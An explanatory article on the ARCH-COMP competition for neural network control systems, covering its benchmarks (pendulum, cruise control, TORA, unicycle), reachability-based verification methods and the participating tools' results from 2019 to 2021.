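# The ARCH-COMP competition for neural network control systems, 2019 to 2026: problems, tools and results

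## What the competition asks a tool to prove

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for research software that tries to prove how a physical system will behave. It is part of the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). A continuous system, like a swinging pendulum, changes smoothly over time, and a hybrid system, like a heater with a thermostat, also switches abruptly. The competition is divided into categories, each with its own yearly report. *ARCH-COMP21 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Johnson, 2021) lists the tools in five categories: linear dynamics, nonlinear dynamics, stochastic models, theorem proving for hybrid systems, and artificial intelligence and neural network control systems (AINNCS).

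AINNCS began in 2019. A neural network control system is a physical system whose control input comes from a neural network that reads the system's state. The problems include a car that keeps its distance from the car in front, a quadrotor that climbs to a set altitude and a spacecraft that approaches another one. Engineers train such controllers on examples or by trial and error, and small changes to a trained network's input sometimes change its output drastically. Even a thousand test runs without a failure therefore don't guarantee that the system behaves as required from the starting states between those tested. The AINNCS tools try to prove that it does so from every starting state in a given set.

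### A competition without a ranking

Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University has co-written all eight AINNCS reports, and the first author is always from Vanderbilt. Most of the other authors develop the competing tools. Some organisers also compete. Vanderbilt entered its own tool, NNV, every year until 2025, and Matthias Althoff, who edits the workshop's proceedings with Goran Frehse, also works on CORA, which has competed since 2022.

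The participants agree on the problems, called benchmarks, in a forum on the ARCH website, where anyone can register. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) concede in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that reaching agreement required compromises and that the chosen benchmarks may favor some tools over others. They also publish the code behind the results.

The organisers call the competition friendly and name no winner. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the diversity of the problems and the newness of the category. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) adds that the tools had not run on a shared computer. That obstacle has since gone, but the organisers still name no winner because, as they repeat every year, they want to show the whole range of existing tools, whereas an ordinary journal or conference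 paper has to present a new technique. Outside AINNCS, the *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (2021) for nonlinear dynamics does not rank its tools either.

| Edition | Year | Tools | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2020 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2021 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 2022 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 2023 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 2024 | 5 | 12 |
| 7 | 2025 | 5 | 12 |
| 8 | 2026 | 4 | 12 |

One published number differs from this count. The abstract of *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) calls that year's edition the "8th", but the body calls it the sixth. The sixth is right, since *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) counts the following year as the seventh. The slip may come from the neighbouring category for linear dynamics, where *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Althoff, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2021) counts 2021 as the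 fifth edition, which would make 2024 the eighth.

There is also more work than the number of benchmarks suggests, because a benchmark can come with several controllers, specifications or settings, and each combination is an instance that receives its own verdict. CORA's results for the 12 benchmarks of 2026 fill 23 rows, eight of which are for a single problem about aircraft collision avoidance.

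### The closed loop

The single pendulum, a benchmark since 2020, has only two state variables and shows the whole task. A ball of mass m sits at the end of a massless rod of length L, and a torque T turns the rod. The angle θ measures how far the rod leans from upright, θ′ is its angular velocity and θ″ its angular acceleration. With gravity g and friction c, the equation of motion is

θ″ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ′)/(mL²).

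The benchmark sets m = L = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 0. Then g/L = 2 and 1/(mL²) = 8, so the equation becomes

θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T.

The first term is gravity, which pushes a leaning rod further over. Only the second term can bring it back. Engineers call the controlled object the plant, and every plant in the category has the form x′ = f(x, u), where x is the list of state variables and u is the control input. For the pendulum, x is the pair (θ, θ′) and u is the torque.

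A feedforward neural network computes the torque. It passes numbers in one direction through a sequence of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to them, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU) or a smooth S-shaped curve (sigmoid or tanh). The controllers are small by today's standards. According to Sasaki and colleagues, none has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Johnson and colleagues describe training the pendulum's controller by behaviour cloning. A conventional optimal-control procedure first generates torques that bring the pendulum to its goal from various starting states, and the network then learns to imitate them. This training does not guarantee how the network behaves in states between the examples.

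The network controls the plant at fixed intervals, an arrangement called sample-and-hold. At time zero, the controller reads θ and θ′ and computes a torque. That torque stays constant for one control period, 0.05 seconds for the pendulum, while the rod moves according to its equation. Then the controller reads the new state and computes the next torque. Sample-and-hold matters for the proof because the torque on the rod is based on a state up to 0.05 seconds old.

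Each benchmark also has a version for tools that work in discrete time. It uses forward Euler integration, which updates the state from x to x + f(x)Δt once per time step Δt. This is a slightly different system, so a proof about it does not apply to the continuous-time version.

In AINNCS, the network's output controls the plant, the plant's new state becomes the network's next input, and tools must prove a property of the plant's states over time. In a separate competition, VNN-COMP (the Verification of Neural Networks Competition), tools analyze the network alone, checking whether its outputs can leave a given range for a given range of inputs.

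### Sets in place of single runs

The pendulum can start with any θ between 1.0 and 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees from upright) and any θ′ between 0 and 0.2 radians per second. The specification requires θ to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. Almost every permitted start is outside that range, often with the rod still falling, so the controller has half a second to bring the rod within it.

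This requirement is tight. From the worst corner, θ = 1.175 and θ′ = 0.2, a constant angular acceleration a brings the angle to 1.175 + 0.1 + 0.125a after half a second, which is at most 1 only if a is −2.2 or lower. Gravity contributes about +1.85 at the starting angle, so the torque has to be about −0.5 from the first period on. Earlier editions allowed starting angles up to 1.2, which pushes the necessary acceleration to −2.4, and there the controller fails. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) describes how the tool JuliaReach started from the highest corner of that larger set and found a violation within eleven control periods, at or just after the deadline. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) still used the larger set, and a later edition cut the maximum starting angle to 1.175. A verdict that a controller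 is safe or unsafe therefore holds only for one initial set and one specification.

The initial set contains infinitely many states, so simulations cannot try them all. The tools work with whole sets instead. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time if it starts in the initial set. If a tool could compute this set exactly for every moment between 0.5 and 1 second, it would only have to check that every θ in it lies between 0 and 1. But the exact set cannot be computed for almost all nonlinear plants. The network adds to the difficulty, because even checking a network on its own is NP-complete, and no known method for such problems stays fast as the networks grow.

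The tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true reachable set and usually some extra states. It has to cover the time between the controller's readings as well as the readings themselves, since the rod could leave the band and return within one period. If the whole over-approximation satisfies the specification, every true trajectory does too. This makes the method sound, meaning that it never reports "verified" when the specification is false of the model. But the extra states can violate the specification even when no true trajectory does, so a tool may fail to verify a specification that is true.

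Suppose a tool computes that θ lies between 0.70 and 1.02 at half a second. If the true range is 0.74 to 0.98, the controller is fine, and the computed range overlaps the forbidden angles only because the tool overestimated. But the true range might also be 0.74 to 1.01, in which case some starting states fail. The computed range is consistent with both, so the tool has proved neither. It has to compute a tighter set or find a starting state that fails.

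Each instance ends in one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the tool has proved the specification for the whole initial set. "Falsified" means that it has found at least one trajectory that violates the specification. "Unknown" means that it has done neither, which is not evidence against the controller.

To falsify a property, a tool must find a trajectory that violates it. Simulation can find one, but it computes the motion with small numerical errors, and *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) warns that a simulation without error bounds may yield wrong results even for a deterministic model. JuliaReach therefore computes a set that encloses the trajectory from its chosen starting point. CORA simulates random runs and then confirms any violating run by reachability analysis. The 2026 description of CROWN-Reach mentions a falsifier that samples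 trajectories, but no such confirmation. The difference hardly matters for a violation by a wide margin, but for a narrow one, "falsified" is stronger evidence from JuliaReach or CORA than from CROWN-Reach.

In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each returned "verified" in under five seconds on the pendulum with the smaller initial set. The fourth tool, immrax, returned "falsified", but it analysed an idealised loop in which the torque changes continuously with the state.

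### Staying, reaching and avoiding

The specification determines what the computed set must satisfy. Some problems require the system to stay in a safe region, so a proof needs the whole over-approximation to remain inside that region at all times. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the distance between the cars must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The pendulum benchmark is also a safety problem, although its requirement applies only from half a second onward and the results tables label it "reach".

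Other problems require the system to reach a goal. For example, a model car with four state variables has ten seconds to reach a small box that restricts its position, heading and speed together. An over-approximation that only touches the goal doesn't prove that the system reaches it, because the part that touches may be excess. The usual proof shows that at some moment the entire computed set lies inside the goal. This is more than the specification requires, since different starting states could arrive at different times. The extra requirement is hard to meet for the model car, because simulations show that the car enters the box only at the last moment, and JuliaReach's developers report that the analysis needs high precision to fit the final set inside.

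In the third type of problem, the system must avoid a given region. For example, a rotating rigid body must not enter a particular box in its six-dimensional state space within three seconds, and a proof must show that the computed set of reachable states stays outside that box throughout. The navigation benchmark requires a robot both to avoid an obstacle for six seconds and to be in its goal region at the end.

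### Twenty passes through the loop

To verify the pendulum up to one second, a tool has to go through the control loop 20 times. In each round, it passes the current set of states through the network to get a set of possible torques, then passes both sets through the equation of motion for 0.05 seconds. The resulting set of states is the input for the next round. If that set includes states the pendulum can't reach, the tool has to carry those forward too.

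Part of the excess comes from the shape a tool uses to store its sets. In a made-up example without sampling, a controller cancels gravity and pulls the rod like a spring, so that θ″ = −θ. If one plots the angle against the angular velocity, every state circles the origin, and the initial rectangle, 0.175 wide and 0.2 high, turns by 0.05 radians per period without changing size or shape. A tool that stores only upright boxes must draw a new upright box around the turned one after each period. The new box has corners that no trajectory visits, but the tool includes them when it turns the box in the next period, so the box after that is larger still. After 20 periods, the true range of angles is 0.26 radians wide and the computed range is 0.48. After a full turn, about 126 periods, the true set is back where it started and the box is some 400 times too large. Researchers call this growth the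 wrapping effect. The competing tools use shapes that follow a turning set better than upright boxes do, and much of the difference between the tools lies in the choice of shape.

The network adds further excess because the tools replace its nonlinear activation functions with simpler bounds. If the computed range of torques is too wide by 0.1, the equation multiplies this by 8, and over 0.05 seconds the range of angular velocities grows by an extra 0.04, a fifth of its width in the initial set, from one pass through the network. A tool that keeps only the range of torques also loses the link between each torque and its state. It must then allow for the rod leaning furthest while receiving the weakest correction, even if the network would never produce that combination.

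A good controller counteracts some of this growth, since it draws both real and spurious states towards the goal. When the computed set still grows too much, the analysis fails even on systems that look harmless. On the spacecraft benchmark, CORA's simulated trajectories seem stable, but the computed set "explodes over time", as Sasaki and colleagues put it, and the result is "unknown". They also suspect that frequent control steps make the analysis more conservative on the cart-pole benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification runs to 10 seconds, so a tool has to analyse 500 control steps, compared with 20 for the pendulum.

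Tools commonly remedy this by splitting the initial set into pieces and analysing each one separately. Verifying every piece verifies the whole set, and finding a violation in any piece falsifies the specification. Smaller pieces wrap less, so the computed ranges are tighter. In the spring example, the computed range of angles after 20 periods is 0.48 wide without splitting, 0.37 when the initial rectangle is cut into 2 × 2 pieces, and 0.32 with 4 × 4 pieces. The true width is 0.26.

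Curved functions gain more from splitting. Over the full range of starting angles, the tangent to 2 sin θ at the midpoint is off by up to about 0.007. Over half the range, the error falls below 0.002, because halving the width divides this kind of error by four. Splitting also helps with goals, because the pieces may reach the goal at different times.

For the pendulum, JuliaReach split the initial set into 3 × 4 boxes of unequal size and analysed all twelve in a total of four seconds. Computing time rises steeply with the number of uncertain variables, because halving every side gives four pieces for the pendulum, which has two such variables, and 64 for the quadrotor, which has six. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to verify them, even though it worked on pieces in parallel.

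The number of pieces needed also depends on the controller. The navigation benchmark has two networks for the same robot and the same initial set, one trained in the standard way and one trained to account for uncertainty about the state. CROWN-Reach verified the first with 640 pieces and the second with 25. Splitting may also never finish. In 2019 the plant analysis inside NNV kept dividing the initial states of one benchmark for precision until it ran out of memory. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attributed this to over-approximation error that had grown too large for the error bounds they had set.

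## 2019: the first edition, with three tools and five problems

By 2019, some tools could prove properties of a neural network on its own, and others could compute reachable sets for physical systems without a network. The network tools used piecewise linear constraints, which suit ReLU networks but cannot capture the nonlinear motion of most plants, as *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) points out. Chaining one tool of each kind doesn't work well. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) tests this approach on a cart with a rotating weight. The starting set was a box only 0.01 wide in each of the four state variables, but after two control periods the computed set was too large to continue.

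Manzanas Lopez and colleagues added a category for plants controlled by neural networks because most recent work had verified networks in isolation. They published the results on 25 May 2019, about six weeks after the ARCH workshop met in Montreal. Three tools took part: NNV from Vanderbilt University, Sherlock from the University of Colorado and Verisig from the University of Pennsylvania.

### Five problems

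| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons in the controller | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | layers of 24, 48, 12 and 2 | bring the pole upright and keep it there; for at least 12 s, cart position within ±2.4 and pole within 15° of upright |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3, 5, 7 or 10 hidden layers of 20 | keep a safe distance for 5 s |
| Benchmark 7 | 3 | hidden layers of 300 and 200 | bring all variables within 0.032 of zero in 2 s |
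| TORA (benchmark 9) | 4 | 3 hidden layers of 100 | keep the variables between −1 and 1 for 20 s |
| Unicycle (benchmark 10) | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 | reach a goal box within 10 s |

The numbered problems come from the ten benchmarks on which Dutta and colleagues tested Sherlock. Adaptive cruise control, TORA and the unicycle were in this first edition and were still in the competition in 2026.

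In adaptive cruise control, each of the two cars has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration γ, with

x′ = v, v′ = γ, γ′ = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001v².

Here a is the commanded acceleration, which the car takes about half a second to follow, and the last term is friction. The lead car brakes with a = −2, and the network chooses a for the following car. It reads the set speed of 30, the required time gap of 1.4 seconds, its own speed, the distance and the relative speed. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 with a speed of 32 to 32.2, the follower between 10 and 11 with a speed of 30 to 30.2, and both accelerations start at zero. For five seconds, the specification requires

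x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_ego,

where "ego" is the following car. This is not a demanding requirement. If the follower just held its speed at 30.2, the smallest possible gap after five seconds would be about 67, and the rule asks for about 52. A tool can overestimate quite a lot and still prove it.

TORA stands for "translational oscillations by a rotational actuator". A spring connects a cart to a wall, and a weight on a rotating arm inside the cart has to damp the cart's swings. With x₁ and x₂ for the cart's position and velocity, and x₃ and x₄ for the arm's angle and angular velocity, the equations are

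x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, x₃′ = x₄, x₄′ = u.

The network sets u once per second. The initial set is x₁ ∈ [0.6, 0.7], x₂ ∈ [−0.7, −0.6], x₃ ∈ [−0.4, −0.3] and x₄ ∈ [0.5, 0.6].

The safe range in the table is probably a mistake. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues print it as [−1, 1]³, although the system has four variables, while Dutta and colleagues use −2 to 2. The system also seems to leave the narrower range. Dutta and colleagues publish a polynomial that approximates their controller over this initial set. If the competition used the same controller, a trajectory starting at (0.7, −0.7, −0.4, 0.5) reaches an x₂ of about −1.002 after 0.8 seconds.

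The unicycle is a simple model of a car, with position (x₁, x₂), heading x₃ and speed x₄:

x₁′ = x₄ cos x₃, x₂′ = x₄ sin x₃, x₃′ = u₂, x₄′ = u₁ + w.

The network outputs an acceleration u₁ and a turning rate u₂ every 0.2 seconds. The disturbance w lies in [−0.0001, 0.0001]. The car starts with x₁ ∈ [9.5, 9.55], x₂ ∈ [−4.5, −4.45], x₃ ∈ [2.1, 2.11] and x₄ ∈ [1.5, 1.51]. Within ten seconds it must reach the box x₁ ∈ [−0.6, 0.6], x₂ ∈ [−0.2, 0.2], x₃ ∈ [−0.06, 0.06] and x₄ ∈ [−0.3, 0.3]. It therefore has to cover a distance of about 10.5 and arrive almost at rest, with a heading close to zero.

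### Star sets in NNV

NNV follows a set of inputs through the network layer by layer. It stores the set as a star, which consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to vₘ and linear constraints on the coefficients. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define it as all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with Cα ≤ d.

For example, a square with corners at (±1, ±1) has its centre at the origin, basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints that α₁ and α₂ each lie between −1 and 1.

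A layer first computes weighted sums, Wx + b. This takes little computation for a star, because NNV only has to multiply the centre and the basis vectors by W and add b to the centre, leaving the constraints unchanged. For methods that describe the set by inequalities on x itself, this step takes the most computation.

NNV then applies ReLU one neuron at a time, replacing negative values with zero. In the square, x₁ can be positive or negative, so NNV splits the star at x₁ = 0 by adding a constraint to each half. ReLU leaves the right half unchanged and flattens the left half onto the vertical line x₁ = 0. Both results are stars, and their union is exactly the set that ReLU produces.

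Each cut can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons may produce up to 2ᴺ of them. NNV reduces this number by first computing the range of each neuron's input and cutting only where that range includes zero. Tran and colleagues report that the actual number is usually far below the worst case.

They also offer a cheaper version that keeps a single star. Suppose a neuron's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0. NNV introduces a new coefficient for the output y and requires only that

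y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose the ReLU curve in a triangle. With l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 for an input of 0, although the true output is 0. This approximation saves a lot of computation because each neuron now adds at most one coefficient and three constraints.

Stars are also useful in a control loop. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains that the set of states and the set of control inputs share the same coefficients α. NNV can therefore match each control input to its state. If the plant is linear and moves in discrete steps, NNV can compute the next set of states exactly, as a union of stars. Tran and colleagues used this to verify an emergency braking system for which a method based on polyhedra had failed.

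None of the five plants in the 2019 competition is linear, so NNV could not use this exact method for the whole loop. It passed the plant to CORA, which was not yet competing. NNV still uses star sets, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes versions for convolutional and recurrent networks too.

### Sherlock's polynomials

Sherlock started as a tool for computing the range of a network's outputs. A range does not show which control belongs to which state, which is why the simple chain of tools failed on TORA. Dutta and colleagues therefore replace the network with a polynomial in the state plus an error interval, called a Taylor model. The Taylor model only has to be valid for the states the system can be in at the current reading, and Sherlock computes a new one for each reading.

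To find the polynomial, Sherlock samples states from the current set, runs the network on each and fits a low-degree polynomial to the outputs. The network might behave differently between the samples, so Sherlock still needs a guaranteed bound on the difference between the network and the polynomial. Computing the largest difference directly is too hard for existing solvers, even with tiny networks.

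Sherlock avoids this problem by dividing the set of states into boxes and replacing the polynomial on each box with a linear function that matches it to within a chosen tolerance. The ReLU network and the replacement are then both piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear program, which uses 0-1 variables to select the pieces, can find the largest difference between them. Adding the tolerance to this difference gives an error bound that holds for every state in the set.

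For TORA's initial set, Dutta and colleagues obtained

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The error is at most 0.018. Over the initial set, the value of this polynomial varies by about 0.43. A tool that only knows the range of u has to allow for all of that variation in every state, whereas with the polynomial the uncertainty for a given state is only 0.036 wide.

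The tool Flow\*, which Chen and Sankaranarayanan had helped to develop, then computes the plant's motion for one control period. It too uses Taylor models, so this step preserves the link between state and control.

Dutta and colleagues name two weaknesses. When the initial set is large, the polynomial needs a high degree to keep the error small. And if trajectories drift apart before they converge, the overestimation can still grow rapidly.

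### Verisig's differential equations

Verisig also uses Flow\*, but for the network as well as the plant. Ivanov and colleagues make this possible by rewriting the network as differential equations. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has the slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). For a fixed input x, they define g(t) = σ(tx), which gives

g′ = x g(1 − g).

At t = 0, g is 0.5 for every x, and at t = 1 it equals σ(x), so one can evaluate a neuron by starting at 0.5 and following the equation for one unit of time.

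Ivanov and colleagues give a small example with two neurons and two inputs, the first between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2. The neurons compute σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1) and σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2), and the output is three times the first plus five times the second. For the inputs 2 and 1, both weighted sums are 0.9, so both neurons follow g′ = 0.9g(1 − g) from 0.5 to 0.711, and the output is 5.69. Because all the weights are positive, these smallest inputs give the smallest output, and the largest inputs, 3 and 2, give the largest output, 6.49. A reachability tool that starts from the whole range of inputs should compute an interval that contains both outputs and is not much wider than the range between them.

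For a network with several layers, Verisig builds a hybrid system with one mode per layer. When the clock reaches 1, the system jumps to the next mode. The jump computes the next layer's weighted sums from the values just reached, resets every g to 0.5 and restarts the clock. No time passes for the plant while this clock runs. The method also works for tanh, which satisfies a similar equation.

The rewriting is exact, so any overapproximation comes from Flow\*. Ivanov and colleagues found that the computing time for the network grew linearly with the number of layers, while that of a method based on mixed-integer programming grew exponentially. The mixed-integer method was faster on small networks, however, and the networks in the competition were small.

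Verisig was also slow on its own tests. In one, an underpowered car must gather momentum to get up a hill. Verisig took between 8 and 24 minutes on each of twelve slices of the starting positions. It failed on the thirteenth because the controller itself missed the required score in a run from the edge of that slice.

Verisig did not support ReLU, because ReLU is not differentiable at zero and does not solve a smooth equation of this kind. Its successor, Verisig 2.0, still required differentiable activation functions, according to *POLAR-Express* (2023).

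### Who could try what

All the controllers that the organisers supplied used ReLU or linear activations. NNV and Sherlock could read them, but Verisig could not. Its developers trained tanh controllers to use in place of the supplied ones for cruise control and the cart-pole, and submitted nothing for the other three problems.

| Benchmark | NNV | Sherlock | Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | no result | no result | verified for 0.5 s, part of the initial set; 947 s per piece on average |
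| Adaptive cruise control | reachable sets, no time | verified; under 4 s | verified for part of the initial set, no time |
| Benchmark 7 | out of memory | verified; 41 s | no result |
| TORA | reachable sets, no time | verified; 19.2 s | no result |
| Unicycle | no result | verified; 329.3 s | no result |

NNV's developers published plots of the reachable sets for cruise control and TORA but did not state a verdict. They had no result for the unicycle because that version of NNV allowed only one control input and the unicycle has two. They removed the restriction after the competition.

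None of the three tools solved the cart-pole problem. Its network has two outputs, and the plant receives a force of +10 or −10 depending on which is larger. If the computed set contains some states that lead to +10 and others that lead to −10, a tool has to follow both possibilities, and after k such decisions there may be 2ᵏ paths. NNV's developers gave this switching as their reason for having no result.

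Verisig did follow the paths for half a second. Its developers divided the ranges of the pole's angle and angular velocity into 100 pieces and restricted the cart's position and velocity each to a tenth of its range. The computation covered one hundredth of the initial set and took about 26 hours. At that rate, covering the whole initial set for the same half second would take around 110 days, and the specification runs for at least 12 seconds.

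The "verified" cruise-control results also don't show that the tools covered the whole initial set. Verisig's result covers only 1/640 of it by volume. Its developers write that the rest could be verified in pieces of similar size, but they don't report doing so. Sherlock's developers claim the full range and also mention splitting it, but the sets they show are for a lead car that starts between 90 and 91, not between 90 and 110. The time of under four seconds is probably for that piece alone.

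Sherlock has the best record, with four of the five problems. However, three of the four came from its developers' own test suite, and the developers had already analysed them in their paper. They write that Sherlock verified the "safety" of the controllers for benchmark 7 and the unicycle, but both specifications require the system to reach a goal, so it is unclear whether Sherlock verified the full specifications. The report does not state whether the final computed set lay entirely inside the goal box, and showing this is the difficult part of the unicycle problem.

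Sherlock's developers also recorded how the running time was divided between the network and the plant. On benchmark 7, whose network has 500 neurons in two layers, analyzing the network took 95.7 percent of the time. On the unicycle, whose network has 500 neurons in a single layer, Flow\*'s analysis of the plant took 97.3 percent, so a faster method for networks would hardly have helped.

Each team ran its tool on its own computer. NNV and Verisig ran on Intel Core i7-7820HQ processors at 2.9 GHz, with 32 GB of memory for NNV and 8 GB for Verisig. Sherlock ran on a Core i5 at 2.5 GHz with 8 GB. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tell readers to consider both the processors and the efficiency of each tool's programming language.

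Run times vary even for a single tool. In their own paper, Dutta and colleagues report 36.7 seconds for TORA and 1,081 seconds for the unicycle, with the same initial sets and durations as in the competition and a slightly faster processor. The competition times are about half as long for TORA and about a third as long for the unicycle, presumably because the settings differed. A gap of this size between two tools would therefore not show that one method is faster.

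The organisers had their own reasons for not ranking the tools, but the results also provided little basis for a ranking. Cruise control was the only problem on which all three tools had results, and even there Verisig used its own controller.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues regarded the difficulties as the main outcome of the first edition. They concluded from the cart-pole that no feasible method existed for hybrid systems with neural network controllers. Every tool had proved its results only up to a fixed time, so they suggested checking whether the computed sets eventually stop growing, which could extend a proof to all later times. They planned to add tanh and sigmoid controllers in the next editions for a more thorough comparison.

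## 2020 and 2021: more tools and problems, but no common basis for comparison

NNV returned in 2020, but Sherlock and Verisig did not. Three new tools entered that year: OVERT from Stanford University, ReachNN\* from Boston and Northwestern Universities, and VenMAS from Imperial College London. None of these three returned in 2021, when NNV competed with Verisig and another new tool, JuliaReach. Johnson and colleagues published the 2021 results that December.

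Both editions used the same seven problems. The organisers dropped the cart-pole and benchmark 7, kept cruise control, TORA and the unicycle, and added the single pendulum, a double pendulum, an airplane, and VerticalCAS, a system that warns pilots of collisions. They also corrected TORA's safe range to between −2 and 2 for all four variables. TORA gained two more controllers, one with sigmoid activations and one that mixes ReLU and tanh. Their task is to reach a target region, which the organisers did not define in print until 2022.

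### OVERT and VenMAS: the whole loop as one optimisation problem

Sherlock used a mixed-integer linear program only to bound the error of its polynomial. OVERT and VenMAS write the entire control loop as such a program. Its unknowns are the starting state, all later states and the value of every neuron. Its constraints describe the network and the plant, and require the specification to fail. If the program has no solution, no starting state leads to a violation. Both tools solve the program with Gurobi and work in discrete time, so a run of 20 steps becomes 20 linked copies of the network and the plant.

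A ReLU network fits into this format exactly, but most plants do not, because linear constraints cannot express a term like sin θ. OVERT encloses each curved function between piecewise linear bounds. For example, between 1.0 and 1.2 radians, the sine curve lies above the straight line through its end points and below its tangent at 1.1, and the two lines are less than 0.005 apart. Because the bounds depend on θ, the solver cannot combine a small angle with the sine of a large one.

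Since the true curve lies within the bounds, a proof by OVERT holds for the discrete-time plant, apart from rounding errors. A violation needs checking, because the solver may have used a value that is within the bounds but differs from the true sine. On the single pendulum, OVERT found a candidate violation at step 10 in 70 seconds, and its developers were able to turn it into a real violation.

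OVERT can also compute a reachable set by minimising and maximising each variable at a chosen step. This gives an axis-aligned box, which discards the relations between the variables. On the pendulum, the developers computed only four such boxes between steps 10 and 40, and these were much tighter than the boxes they got by computing a new one at every step. On the unicycle, computing fewer boxes made little difference.

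VenMAS comes from research on software agents that act in an environment. The agents may be ReLU networks, and the environment must be piecewise linear. The user states the property in a temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "on every possible path, the state stays safe for the next ten steps". There can be several paths because the environment may be non-deterministic, so the same state and action can have several outcomes. VenMAS puts all the outcomes into the program. The solver searches for a starting state and a series of outcomes that together break the property. If it finds none, the property holds whichever outcomes occur.

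The method is sound and complete, so it always gives an answer if it has enough time. But this applies only to piecewise linear systems, so VenMAS's developers had to replace the sine in TORA and the pendulum with a small neural network trained to imitate it. For the unicycle they trained two more, for x₄ sin x₃ and x₄ cos x₃. They give no bound on the error of these networks, whereas OVERT's lines are guaranteed to contain the sine. VenMAS's proofs for TORA and the unicycle are therefore about an approximation of the plant.

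### ReachNN\*'s Bernstein polynomials

ReachNN\* replaces the network with a polynomial and an error interval, as Sherlock does, but it can handle any mixture of the usual activation functions. It uses Bernstein polynomials. For a function f of one variable s between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(s) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · sᵏ(1 − s)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. To construct it, one only has to evaluate f at d + 1 evenly spaced points. Take ReLU between −1 and 1 with d = 2. The values at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 0 and 1, which gives the polynomial (x + 1)²/4. It is furthest off at the kink, where it is 0.25 and ReLU is 0. With d = 4 the value there is still 0.19. The approximation improves slowly, but it converges for every continuous function, so it doesn't matter which activations the network uses.

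The error bound uses the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. ReachNN\* divides the set of states into small cells. If the constant is 1.2 and no point in a cell is more than 0.01 from its centre, the network's output anywhere in the cell is within 0.012 of its output at the centre. Evaluating the network once per cell therefore bounds its output throughout the cell. There can be many cells, so ReachNN\* processes them in parallel on a graphics card. Flow\* then analyses the plant with the resulting polynomial.

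The polynomials become very large when the network has many inputs. A polynomial of degree d in each of n inputs has (d + 1)ⁿ terms. For the airplane's 12 inputs, this is 4,096 terms at degree 1 and 531,441 at degree 2, and Flow\* ran out of memory.

A network with a large Lipschitz constant makes the error interval wide. To reduce the constant, ReachNN\* can train a new network to imitate the original, a process called knowledge distillation. On cruise control, the computed set became extremely large within ten steps with the original controller. With a distilled controller whose constant was 1.2, ReachNN\* verified the specification in 529 seconds. It also verified TORA with a distilled controller, in 1,226 seconds. This may be useful to an engineer who is free to change the controller, but both proofs apply to the distilled networks, not to those the organisers supplied. On TORA's ReLU/tanh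 controller, ReachNN\* succeeded with the original network in 1,583 seconds.

### JuliaReach, and a faster Verisig

JuliaReach uses a different kind of set for each half of the loop. It follows the plant with Taylor models and the network with zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and generators g₁ to gₘ and contains all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ with every α between −1 and 1.

A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints are the ranges of its coefficients. The range of a variable can be computed by adding up the sizes of the generators, whereas a general star set requires solving a linear program.

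The drawback is a coarser approximation of ReLU. If a neuron's input x lies between −1 and 1, the usual zonotope method allows any output between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. The allowed input-output pairs form a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle that NNV uses, and it includes negative outputs, which ReLU never produces.

In each control period, JuliaReach converts the Taylor model of the states into a zonotope, passes the zonotope through the network and converts the resulting controls back for the plant analysis. The first conversion can add states, because a Taylor model can describe a curved set and a zonotope has flat sides. For example, if a ranges from −1 to 1, the points (a, a²) form a parabola, and the simplest zonotope around them is a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high. JuliaReach's developers write in the 2021 report by Johnson and colleagues that careful conversions keep the precision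 high even after many control periods.

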